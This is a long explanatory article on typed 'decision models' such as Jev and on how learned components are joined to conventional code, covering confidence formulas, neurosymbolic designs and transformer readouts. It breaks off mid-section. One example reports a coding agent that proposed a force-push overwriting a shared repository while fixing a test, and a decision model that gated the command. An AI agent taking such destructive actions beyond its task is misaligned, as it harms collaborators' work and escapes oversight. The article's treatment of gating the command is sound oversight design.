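# Typed decision models inside conventional software

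## What a typed decision component is

A typed decision component is a part of a computer program that asks a trained neural network a question whose possible answers the programmer has already listed. The answer may be one option from a list, a level on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. The network returns it as a value that ordinary code can act on directly, and writes no text. These networks are called decision models. Vendors also call them "System One models", a label that the company TypeSafe AI introduced with its model Jev in September 2026. The label borrows from the distinction between fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised (Denney and DiGiuseppe, *JEV versus LLMs*, 2026).

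Programs have used trained classifiers, such as spam filters, for decades. A spam filter answers one fixed question, whether a message is spam. A decision model instead receives a question and a list of possible answers in plain language with each request, so the same model can sort e-mail and grade essays without retraining.

### A refund request

Suppose a company sells software by subscription, and a customer writes to its support desk: "You took my payment twice in March. Could you put one of them back?" The company wants its program to handle such tickets without staff where that is safe. Ordinary rules can handle most of the steps. The program can look up the account, confirm that two equal payments went through, check that the second is less than 30 days old and hasn't been refunded, and hold any refund above 50 dollars until staff approve it. But it must first decide whether the message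 asks for a refund, which is harder to do with rules. A list of keywords would miss this request because the customer never used the word "refund", and it would wrongly flag a message from someone who wrote "thanks for last week's refund" and wanted nothing.

The program sends the ticket to a decision model with the question "Is the customer asking for a refund?" and gets back a number, say 0.93. The programmer has set a threshold of 0.9. If the number is at or above the threshold, the program goes on to its checks. If it is below, the program abstains, which here means it passes the ticket to a person.

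The decision model is the learned part of this system. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples, and nobody can read a rule from them. Everything else is surrounding code, conventional instructions that a programmer can inspect line by line. The state is the material the model has to decide about, which here is the ticket and anything else the program sends with it, such as the customer's plan and the previous messages.

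This division limits the harm a mistake can do. If the model returns 0.93 for a message that asks for nothing, the worst result is an unrequested refund of 50 dollars or less to someone who did pay twice. If it returns 0.2 for a genuine request, a member of staff spends a minute on it. The rules around the model set both limits, so they would hold even if its outputs were random.

The word "typed" comes from programming, where a type specifies which values a variable may hold. A Boolean variable holds true or false, and an enumeration holds one name from a list the programmer wrote. Types let the rest of the program cover every case in advance. If the only possible answers to "which team?" are billing, technical and sales, three branches of code are enough. A reply in free prose isn't limited to a fixed list. It might be "Billing", "the payments people" or "Probably billing, although the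 error code suggests otherwise", and the program must first extract the answer.

### From an input to a probability

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each doing arithmetic on the previous layer's output. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, needs many such passes to give an answer of any length. It produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text to get probabilities for the next one. This goes on until the network produces a special token that marks the end. Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026), who tested Jev on the control of mobile networks in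 *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making*, write the probability of a whole reply $w_1, \dots, w_L$ to an input $X$ as a product with one factor per token:

$$p(w_{1:L} \mid X) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(w_\ell \mid X, w_{<\ell})$$

Here $w_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens already written. To get a refund decision from a language model, a program has to request a short reply and then convert the reply's tokens into a yes or a no.

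A decision model returns a probability distribution over the declared answers without writing any text. Each answer gets a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1. For the three teams above, the distribution might be 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. TypeSafe AI describes Jev as producing all its answers in a single query. The company has not published Jev's architecture, so outsiders can check how good the numbers are but, as Denney and DiGiuseppe point out, not how the model produces them.

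One test of that is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Suppose that in a month the model gives 500 tickets a probability of 0.8 that the customer wants a refund. If it is well calibrated, about 400 of those customers did want one. If only 300 did, the model is overconfident, and a programmer who expected one mistake in five gets two in five.

Probabilities can add up to 1 without being calibrated. Rahimi and colleagues stress that a model can return valid distributions while being systematically overconfident or underconfident. Calibration also differs from accuracy. If 30% of all tickets ask for refunds, a model that answers 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish refund requests from other tickets. Calibration describes groups of answers, so it guarantees nothing about any single ticket. Probabilities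 that match the frequencies on one collection of texts may not match them on another.

### The request

Rahimi and colleagues describe the whole interface as one function. Write $s$ for the state, $q$ for the question, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of admissible answers and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The model then returns

$$p_\theta(Y \mid s, q, \mathcal{A}), \qquad Y \in \mathcal{A}$$

which is the probability of each answer $Y$ in the set, given the other three. A conventional classifier computes $p_\theta(Y \mid s)$, with the question and the labels settled during development. Moving $q$ and $\mathcal{A}$ to the input side is what allows a programmer to add a fourth team to the list on a Tuesday afternoon by editing the request. The model will return a distribution over four teams at once. Whether it sorts tickets well among the four is a separate matter, and Rahimi and colleagues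 insist on measuring accuracy and calibration afresh for every new task.

The formula doesn't specify the kind of network, and different makers have used different ones. It also shows how much the new category has in common with an older one. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a website that benchmarks Jev against language models, concedes to critics that Jev does zero-shot classification, which means sorting things into categories without training examples for those categories.

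A request has two parts, a state and a set of questions. The state is text or a structured record in JSON, a common notation for data with named fields. For Jev, according to Jevals, the state has to fit in a context window of about 32,000 tokens. Each question has a name that the code uses to look up the answer, an instruction in words, and criteria that describe the possible answers. In the Jevals example, the option "billing" is described as covering payments, payouts, invoices and refunds. These descriptions are part of the input, so changing one could shift the probabilities.

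That example is a real request that Jevals recorded on 21 September 2026. The ticket comes from a customer whose third payout of the week has bounced. The customer must pay two contractors by Friday. Jevals sent Jev four questions about the ticket.

| Question | Type | Declared answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | Choice | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, 0.97 |
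| Does the customer need a reply today? | yes/no | yes, no | probability of yes 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | Calm, Mildly annoyed, Frustrated, Angry | Frustrated, 0.66; expected level 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | yes/no | yes, no | probability of yes 0.07 |

The message is entirely about money and mentions failed payments, so a keyword rule might well have sent it down the refund branch. The program from the example above would not take that branch, because 0.07 is below its threshold of 0.9.

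### Three types of question

A Choice picks one option from a list whose order has no meaning. Jev accepts up to 255 options and returns three fields, which TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists as `choice` (the most probable option), `probabilities` (the full distribution) and `confidence`. The probabilities add up to 1 even when no option fits, so a model that sorts support messages into billing, technical, account or sales will put a job application in one of those four categories. Jevals therefore advises adding an "other" option so that the model can abstain.

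The `choice` field alone does not show a near-tie. In another of Jevals' recorded requests, a coding agent (a language model that does programming tasks) had been told to fix a failing login test and proposed running `git push --force`, a command that overwrites the shared copy of a project. The options were to run the command, ask a person, or block it. Jev put 0.50 on asking and 0.49 on blocking. The `choice` field was "ask", as it would have been if Jev had put 0.99 on asking.

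A Score places the state on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 levels, each of which the programmer describes in words. The levels carry the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the returned score is the expected level: each level's number times its probability, summed. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), who tested Jev for human-like biases in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, give it for $n$ levels as

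$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} i\,p_i$$

Jevals gives the example of a restaurant review that says the food was fine and the service was slow, but the view made up for it. On a scale of Negative (0), Mixed (1), Positive (2) and Glowing (3), Jev gave 0.69 to Mixed and 0.31 to Positive. The score is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31, a little above Mixed.

Such a number is useful for sorting a thousand reviews, but it loses information. A review split evenly between Mixed and Positive scores 1.5, and so does one split evenly between Negative and Glowing, though these are very different situations for whoever has to reply. The average also assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which may not be true of "Calm", "Mildly annoyed", "Frustrated" and "Angry". Code meant to detect angry customers is better off reading the probability of "Angry" directly.

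The yes/no question returns the probability that the answer is yes, as a number between 0 and 1. TypeSafe AI calls this type a "Noul", which Jevals explains as short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution with two outcomes. It has no separate confidence field, since 0.07 for yes already implies 0.93 for no. The refund question is of this type, and the code handles the answer with a single `if` statement and a threshold.

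One request can mix all three types. Jev evaluates every question against the same state, "in parallel and in isolation", in TypeSafe AI's words. Adding a question therefore does not affect the other answers, and the company says it barely changes the response time. Isolation also means that no answer can draw on another. With the `git push` request, Jevals also asked whether the command could overwrite other people's work (0.91 for yes) and whether the task needed it (0.23). Those two answers are reasonable grounds for blocking the command, but neither was used in the Choice, which came out at 0.50 to 0.49. The surrounding code has to combine them.

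Evaluating questions separately does not make their answers statistically independent. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "wants a refund" and 0.5 to "threatens to cancel". The probability that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A program that multiplies the two to get 0.25 assumes they are independent, but customers who want a refund are probably more likely than others to threaten to cancel. If the combination matters, the programmer can ask the model about it in a separate question.

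### Two formulas for confidence

The `confidence` field reduces a distribution to one number that code can compare with a threshold. More than one method can produce this number, and the published figures for Jev are not all consistent.

*Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide to the model, reproduces an example from TypeSafe AI's quickstart. A customer has tried for three days to connect an account with the payment company Stripe and is losing sales, and the model has to choose which team should respond. It assigns 0.840 to technical, 0.159 to billing and 0.001 to sales, with a confidence of 0.596.

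Imperatrice and colleagues give the formula for a Choice with $K$ options as a rescaling of the largest probability:

$$c = \frac{K\,p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

This is 0 when the probability is spread evenly and 1 when it is all on one option. For the Stripe ticket, it is (3 × 0.840 − 1) / 2 = 0.76, well above 0.596.

A measure based on entropy fits much better. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out a distribution is. With $K$ options, it is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when the probability is split evenly. Dividing $H$ by $\ln K$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. For the Stripe ticket, $H$ is about 0.446 and $\ln 3$ is about 1.099, so the score is 1 − 0.406 = 0.594. Rounding in the three printed probabilities is enough to explain the remaining gap of 0.002, but the match is still only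 an inference from one example.

The first formula is the right one for current versions of Jev. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), an evaluation of version 1.14.0, quotes it as the documented definition, in the equivalent form $(p_{\max} - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$. Jev's outputs also match it. In one two-option task, Imperatrice and colleagues found an average probability of 97.15% on the option that Jev chose. The first formula turns this into 2 × 0.9715 − 1 = 0.943, and the average confidence that Jev returned was 94.28%. The entropy measure would have given roughly 0.81. Jev chose the wrong option in all 500 responses, so a high confidence value doesn't show that the answer is correct. The data from Imperatrice and colleagues cover version 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026. TypeSafe AI may have changed the formula in September, or may have written its quickstart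 example before settling on one.

The choice of formula can change what a program does with the same model output. A program that requires a confidence of 0.7 would route the Stripe ticket automatically under the first formula and hold it for a person under the second. The first formula also ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. Imperatrice and colleagues illustrate this with three options, the top one at 0.6. The confidence is 0.4 whether the other two are at 0.3 and 0.1 or at 0.2 each, while the entropy measure would give slightly different values, 0.18 and 0.14. The confidence also depends on the number of options. A top probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.2 with two options and 0.56 with ten, so the same threshold becomes laxer when someone adds options.

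For a fixed number of options, though, the confidence field adds no information to the largest probability. Denney and DiGiuseppe found a correlation of 0.9997 between the two in their own outputs and dropped the confidence field from their analysis. A programmer who compares the largest probability with the threshold doesn't need to know how the confidence is calculated.

For a Score, the calculation takes account of distance. Let $m$ be the most probable level. The formula in Imperatrice and colleagues adds up how far the probability lies from $m$ and compares this with the spread of a uniform distribution around the middle of the scale:

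$$c_S = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i\,|i - m|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|i - \frac{n-1}{2}\right|}\right\}$$

With four levels, the denominator is (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 1. In the restaurant review, the most probable level is Mixed, and 0.31 of the probability lies one step away, so the confidence is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If that 0.31 were on Glowing, two steps away, the confidence would be 0.38. Probability on a distant level lowers the confidence more than the same probability on a neighbouring one, which makes sense for a scale but not for a list of teams, which has no order.

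### The category since September 2026

Almeida (2026), the founder of TypeSafe AI and a former OpenAI researcher, presented Jev in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, a post dated 14 September 2026. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the page for a conference talk by Almeida, dates the announcement one day later. After two years of working in secret, the company released the model in early access and claimed that it was far faster and cheaper than language models and could not hallucinate. Researchers began independent tests before the end of the month.

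OpenAI followed on 22 October 2026, when its Decisions API, through which other companies' programs can call its models, left public beta, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). It has the same three types of answer as Jev, but calls the yes/no question a "predicate". *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news report on the launch, gives a limit of 400 questions per request, double that of the beta, and the state may include images. It also cites an early customer, the document-storage company Box, whose program uses the answers to route business documents and sends the less confident cases to human reviewers, much as the refund program does. OpenAI built the service with GPT-6 Luna, one of its language models, so a company can offer this interface without building a wholly new kind of network.

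Models that anyone can download appeared over the same weeks. Rahimi and colleagues describe AnyJev, open-source software that adds a typed interface to an existing language model without retraining the body of the network. By November, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) had audited seven decision models with openly available parameters, built on the ModernBERT, LFM2.5 and Qwen3.5 network families.

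Google entered the field on 11 November 2026, when Choi and Yu (2026) announced the Gemini Decision model in *Gemini Decisions API*. They describe its decisions as calibrated and multimodal, meaning that the input can include more than text, and say it can take up to 1,000 questions in one pass.

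## Ways of joining a learned part to ordinary code

In the refund program, ordinary code calls the decision model, and rules in that code determine whether a refund is paid. Programmers have also joined learned parts to rule-following ones in other ways. The designs differ mainly in which part calls the other and which part determines the final output.

Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic. The "neuro" part is a neural network, and the "symbolic" part is a program that manipulates explicit items such as names, rules and true-or-false statements. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". Most writers on it use the terms of the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who sorted the combinations into types in a 2020 lecture. In his names for these types, square brackets work like a function call, so Symbolic[Neuro] means a symbolic program that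 calls a network.

| Type | Kautz's name | How the parts connect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A network that translates text |
| 2 | Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| 3 | Neuro\|Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a separate program reasons about them | Answering questions about a picture |
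| 4 | Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Symbolic rules produce the examples that train a network | A network trained on equations that algebra software has solved |
| 5 | Neuro_Symbolic | Rules become part of the network | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner | Mostly an ideal |

Later accounts draw the boundaries between Kautz's types differently. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) describe type 3 as two components side by side, whereas Kautz meant a pipeline. They also extend type 5 to include rules that act through the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, while Kautz described rules as templates for the network's structure. They repeat Kautz's view that no system had yet achieved type 6, though a language model that calls a calculator roughly fits the description. They conclude that the field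 has no universally accepted taxonomy.

### A network inside a search

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the standard example of type 2. A Go position has around 250 legal moves, so a program cannot follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo narrows the search with two networks, which both take the board as input in the form of grids of numbers. The policy network returns a probability for each move, much like the answer to a Choice with one option per point on the board. The value network returns a single number, an estimate of who will win.

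The search itself is conventional code, known as Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions and repeats a short cycle thousands of times before each move. Starting from the current position $s$, it walks down the tree, at each step taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $Q$ is its average result so far, and $c$ is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the code calls the networks. It averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then updates $N$ and uses this average to update $Q$ for every move along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

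The formula lets the search pick a move even when the policy network gave it a low probability. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times and $c$ is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average result of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average result of 0.40. A scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 and B scores 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the search tries B next. Something similar happened in the second game against Lee, when AlphaGo played a very strong move that its policy network had given a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played by a human.

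Kautz's type 2 covers both AlphaGo and the refund program, but they differ in whether more computation can reveal a mistake by the learned part. In AlphaGo, searching further ahead can reveal that an early estimate was poor. The refund program calls its model once and acts on the output. It can check the account, but it can't compute what the customer meant.

### Learned choices in systems software

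Programs that call a learned model once and act on its output were common well before 2026, in places that users never see. Software is full of heuristics, which programmers wrote because the best answer would take too long to compute. Examples include rules for choosing which file to delete from a full cache and how many threads should handle a query. A learned function can replace a heuristic without changes to the rest of the program.

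Three papers describe such systems in detail. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network built into LLVM, a widely used compiler (software that translates source code into machine code). *SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google library that lets engineers replace a heuristic with a learned model by writing a few lines of code.

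| | Decision Service | MLGO | SmartChoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | On a news site: the reader's location and history | 11 numbers about a function call and its surroundings | A record with declared fields |
| Decision | One action from a list | Yes or no | One option from a list |
| Fallback | A default supplied by the application | The hand-written heuristic | A default option, required in every call |
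| Measured gain | Over 25% more clicks on one part of the MSN homepage | Code 3.7% to 5.9% smaller | 9.1% fewer requested bytes missing from a video cache at peak traffic |

The Decision Service and SmartChoices both treat the decision as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the program receives the reward only for the action it took. If MSN shows a reader a sports story, nobody finds out whether the reader would have clicked on a political one. The program therefore has to try some actions at random, and on MSN the Decision Service did this for about a third of its choices. It logged each choice with its probability and waited ten minutes for a click. It retrained continuously and put a new model live every five minutes.

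Editors could override the model's choice by locking a breaking story in place. Agarwal and colleagues warn that systems often log the story that finally appeared rather than the one the model chose, so the model learns from choices it never made. Their service avoids this by recording each choice when the model makes it.

The 25% gain is relative to the editors' own ordering over two weeks, on a segment called the Slate. That ordering was a strong baseline because it had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. On another segment, with ten times the traffic, the gain was 5.3%.

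MLGO uses a neural network to decide which function calls a compiler should inline, meaning replace with a copy of the called function's body. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often makes further simplifications possible, but too many copies make the program bigger. For each call, the network takes as input numbers such as how many blocks of code the called function has and how many places use it, then outputs whether to inline the call.

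Trofin and colleagues used a neural network only to decide what to inline, and left the code that performs the inlining unchanged. The compiler checks whether inlining is permissible before it runs the network, and a hard limit stops the code from growing too much if the network's choices are poor. A wrong choice can therefore make the compiled program larger or slower than it should be, but cannot break it. The network is trained only before release, so the same source code always compiles to the same output. Using the network added about 1% to the compilation time of a large module.

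SmartChoices covers a wider range of decisions. On a flight-search site, it set the number of threads for each query, and average waiting time fell by 25%. In a monitoring service, it decided whether to split a task, and 53% fewer tasks ran past their deadline. The model runs on the same machine as the application and typically returns a result in about 10 microseconds.

SmartChoices returns a default option if no trained model has arrived yet, if the input is malformed or if the model predicts an infinite reward. It cannot detect a valid but bad choice during the call. Testing on held-out data may catch a poor model before it goes live, but individual mistakes will still get through. Golovin and colleagues therefore say that SmartChoices is not for decisions where a single mistake could be serious, such as choosing a medical treatment.

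By 2026 other methods had partly replaced this line of work. Google still used a neural inliner, but *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary code could match it. The researchers had a language model write inlining rules in C++, compiled real software with each version, measured the compiled size and gave the model the results for another attempt. On more than ten Google programs, the best rules reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the network. Those rules took up 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's hand-written heuristic.

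The comparison slightly favored the new rules, because the network was about two years old and was trained on an approximation of final program size, while the rules were tuned on the actual size. Still, the result suggests that when the state is a few dozen numbers, a learned model may be more useful for writing the rule than for making each decision. Trofin co-wrote both papers.

Microsoft's Personalizer was a commercial bandit product that took a context and a set of possible actions and determined the best one, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services*. Microsoft closed it to new deployments in September 2023 and set its retirement for 1 October 2026, less than three weeks after Jev appeared, according to the *Personalizer documentation*.

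### Turning text into symbols

The inliner's input is already numeric, but a court or a support desk starts with text, which must be turned into facts before rules can process it. Rulemapping, a method for drawing legal rules as trees, uses a language model for this step. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) reports a test of the method on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which prohibits incitement to hatred.

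A lawyer first breaks the offence into a tree of yes/no questions. Three conditions must all hold: the post attacks someone, it could disturb the public peace, and the target is protected. An attack is either incitement to hatred or a call for violence. A protected target is a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual who belongs to one of these. This gives six questions at the leaves of the tree. For each question, the language model receives the post and legal material selected for that question, and must reply yes or no. A program checks the format of each reply and combines the answers with AND and OR.

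One of von Cossel's examples is a post saying that ethnic Germans should be wiped out. It calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected group. But under the legal commentary that von Cossel follows, the post can't disturb the public peace in the required sense, because it attacks the majority population. The conditions are joined by AND, so a single "no" means the post is not punishable under this provision. A model asked only whether the post was illegal could easily be misled by how offensive it is.

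In the tests, 34% to 49% of the posts that the language models flagged with unconstrained prompting were illegal. With Rulemapping, 80% to 86% of the flagged posts were illegal, and the system still found 82% to 89% of the illegal posts. The selected legal material may explain part of the improvement, and von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group. However, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, includes measurements in which a model alone did as well as the combination, or better.

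Rulemapping also shows that Kautz's types are hard to apply consistently. Von Cossel puts it in type 2 with AlphaGo, because the tree calls the model. But it looks like type 3 when judged by the flow of information, since the model turns text into truth values and a separate program reasons with them. Handschuh and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping some of their patterns by what passes between the parts and others by which part controls the other.

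### Rules that act only during training

In all these designs, the rules still run when the system is in use. Kautz's type 5 instead builds them into the network. Scaraggi and colleagues explain that Logic Tensor Networks turn logical statements into numerical expressions, and training penalises the network for violating them.

Suppose the rule is that every refund request is a billing matter, and the network gives a message 0.9 for "refund request" but only 0.3 for "billing". Fuzzy logic can grade this combination because it allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, where ordinary logic has only true and false. One common fuzzy version of "if A then B" has the value $\min(1,\ 1 - A + B)$, which here is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. Training adds the shortfall from 1, which is 0.6, to the loss alongside the usual penalty for wrong labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

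The network can reduce that penalty by raising its score for "billing" or lowering its score for "refund request". The rule doesn't determine which, so the network has to learn that from labelled examples. After training, it will probably follow the rule on messages like those it was trained on, but no code enforces the rule on a new one. If the company needs every refund request to go to billing, an `if` statement is safer.

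### Two meanings of one program

A program that contains a learned part has two meanings, both defined in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The evaluation semantics is what the program outputs with the network as it is, and the ground truth semantics is what it would output if the network were always right.

Write $f$ for the network and $\hat f$ for an oracle, an imagined function that always returns the true answer. Let $P_f$ be the program running with the network and $P_{\hat f}$ the same program running with the oracle. Every line of ordinary code is identical in the two. The program goes wrong on an input $x$ when

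$$P_f(x) \neq P_{\hat f}(x)$$

Barnaby and colleagues give the example of a program that reads four digits from a handwritten ledger and counts those greater than 5. The network might mistake the second digit, a badly written 0, for an 8. The program would then return 3 instead of 2, even though the counting code has no bug.

Whether a network's error changes the output depends on the code around it. If the code only checks whether the third digit is greater than 5, confusing a 6 with a 9 makes no difference. In the Rulemapping example, the post is not punishable because the condition about public peace fails, so a wrong "no" on whether it calls for violence doesn't change the result. A wrong "yes" on public peace would make the post punishable.

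The gap also causes trouble when software builds the program from examples. Barnaby and colleagues describe a user who wants to crop photographs to the people holding baseball bats. The user supplies the right output for one picture, but the object detector misses one of the bats. The correct program then produces the wrong output for that picture, so the software discards it. To prevent this, they let the network return a set of plausible answers, such as {0, 8}, and keep any program that could produce the user's output with one of them. The software then asks the user questions to narrow the choice. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, with about five questions per task, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%.

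For the refund program, $P_{\hat f}$ is the behavior the programmer intended, which is to refund customers who ask for their money back and paid twice. Code review, or tests that replace the model with hand-written answers, can establish that the rules do this when the answers are correct. But measuring how often $P_f$ departs from $P_{\hat f}$ requires real tickets with known answers.

Known answers are harder to get for some questions than for others. Staff will mostly agree on whether a customer wants a refund, but they may well disagree on whether the same customer is "Frustrated" or "Angry", and then there is no single oracle to compare the network with. Von Cossel faced a version of this problem with hate speech and measured the results against labels from both laypeople and legal experts.

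### Where the 2026 decision models fit

A decision model is usually a type 2 component, a function that ordinary code calls. Like the network in type 3, it also turns text into values that rules can process. It could fill the leaves of a Rulemapping tree directly, so the code would not have to parse a written "yes".

The main change from the older components is that each request includes its own question and options in plain language. According to *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, the state can also include retrieved passages or the history of an interaction. MLGO's network cannot accept any of this because it has 11 inputs with fixed meanings and answers only one question.

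SmartChoices and the Decision Service, which have been used in caches and web pages, resemble decision models in some ways. SmartChoices accepts strings as part of the state. Both can choose among options that did not exist during training, such as today's news stories, if the application describes them with the same features as the old ones. But both learn from the logs of one application, so they have no data to learn from when a new kind of decision is introduced. A decision model can answer a question about refunds as soon as a company starts using it, based only on the wording of the request.

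Programmers give up some things in exchange. The bandit systems improved as clicks came in, whereas the interface that Jev introduced has no way to receive a reward. SmartChoices requires a default option, but with a decision model the programmer has to remember to provide one, through a threshold or an "other" option. The network that MLGO added to a compiler took up 115 kilobytes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) mentions an open decision model with 0.6 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would need about ten thousand times as much space. Calling a model that size for every function in a large program would be impractical.

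Handschuh and colleagues would have a more basic objection, because they require every combination to accept a statement only on evidence the rules can check, such as a quotation that really occurs in the source. The model's confidence may be recorded, but it is not a reason to accept the statement. Decision models encourage the opposite practice, since they are promoted mainly for giving a probability that code can act on. The refund program combines the two approaches, using the 0.93 to move on to the next step but paying out only after it finds two equal payments in the account. For a question like "How frustrated is the customer?", the program has no such record to check and must rely on the probability alone.

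The shared interface makes the learned part easy to replace. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev alongside 23 openly available configurations that accept the same kinds of request, including five ordinary language models whose probabilities for the option letters served as the answer. According to AI Engineer, TypeSafe AI itself publishes an adapter that puts a language model behind the interface. A company can therefore run the same tickets through several models without changing its refund rules, though a threshold of 0.9 chosen for one model may be wrong for another.

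## How one pass through a network answers every question

The interface specifies what a decision model receives and returns, but not how it computes the answer. Developers of open models have mostly used one of three constructions. The simplest reads the answer from an ordinary language model's scores for the next token. Another, which takes more compute, runs the network separately for each possible answer. The most elaborate, NDM-Block, arranges the whole request as a tree and processes it in a single forward pass.

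All three use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of its input, and every layer updates all the vectors. Part of the update is attention, which mixes a weighted average of other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. In "You took two payments, put one back", attention can carry information about payments into the vector for "one". Language models are causal, so each token attends only to earlier ones. In encoders, the other common type, tokens attend in both directions.

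### Reading the answer from the next token

Suppose a program has to send a ticket to billing, technical, account or sales. It writes the ticket, the question and the four options, lettered A to D, into a prompt that ends with "Answer:". The language model runs once and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does. The program keeps only the scores for the four letters and rescales them into a probability distribution.

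*General Decision Models* (2026) names this method the First-Token Decision Readout. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the final vector at the last position of the prompt $x$, and let $w_\ell$ be the vector that the model's output layer holds for token $\ell$. The score of a token is the product $w_\ell^\top h_\theta(x)$. If $\ell(y)$ is the letter for option $y$ and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of valid options, then

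$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(w_{\ell(y)}^\top h_\theta(x)\right)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} \exp\left(w_{\ell(y')}^\top h_\theta(x)\right)}$$

This operation, a softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A language model normally applies it to the whole vocabulary. Here the sum in the denominator covers only the options, and the method needs no new parameters.

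*Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) does all this in a short Python script with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Asked for the color of the sky, the model gave 0.9988 to "Blue" and 0.0012 to "I don't know". On 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a public test with five options per question, it chose the right option 59% of the time (guessing would give 20%). But asked where one would most likely find a bat, it gave 0.9978 to "Cave" and 0.0004 to "Baseball game". The number is the probability the model assigns to the letter "A" coming next, which is not the same as the chance that A is right.

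Rescaling also hides how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all. Say the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.15, and the other 0.25 to tokens that aren't letters, such as "The". Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. If the model had given "A" 0.0060 and "B" 0.0015, the result would be the same, although the model would almost never answer with a letter. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, an online demonstration of the method, includes a warning that the scores leave out other answers the model might prefer.

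When a question has many options, there aren't enough letters to label them all, so *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) uses bracketed identifiers instead. An identifier can span several tokens, and identifiers that start with the same tokens share a branch of a tree, so the method works for any number of options. Li and Wagle also let the model write some reasoning before they read off the probabilities. This raised accuracy on hard tasks, but it brings back the token-by-token writing that decision models were meant to avoid.

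The readout can also serve as a starting point for training. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a small separate layer, or head, computes one score per option from the model's last vector. The head starts as a copy of the output layer's parameters for the option letters, so before training it gives the same answers as the plain readout.

One weakness comes from the causal design, which lets the model attend to option A when it processes option B, but not the reverse. Swapping the two changes the computation and may change the answer. The model may also prefer certain letters, whatever they stand for. For these reasons, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) argue in *Bongard* for scoring the options themselves instead of reading decisions from vocabulary tokens.

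### Scoring each answer separately

*BranchOne* (Demir, 2026) describes a model that does this in the most direct way. In one example, the message is "The package arrived, but the item inside is broken", and there are three candidate answers: arrange a replacement, track a missing parcel, or send a receipt. BranchOne builds one input for each candidate. Each input contains the message and the question, followed by the candidate's description and the word "Decision:".

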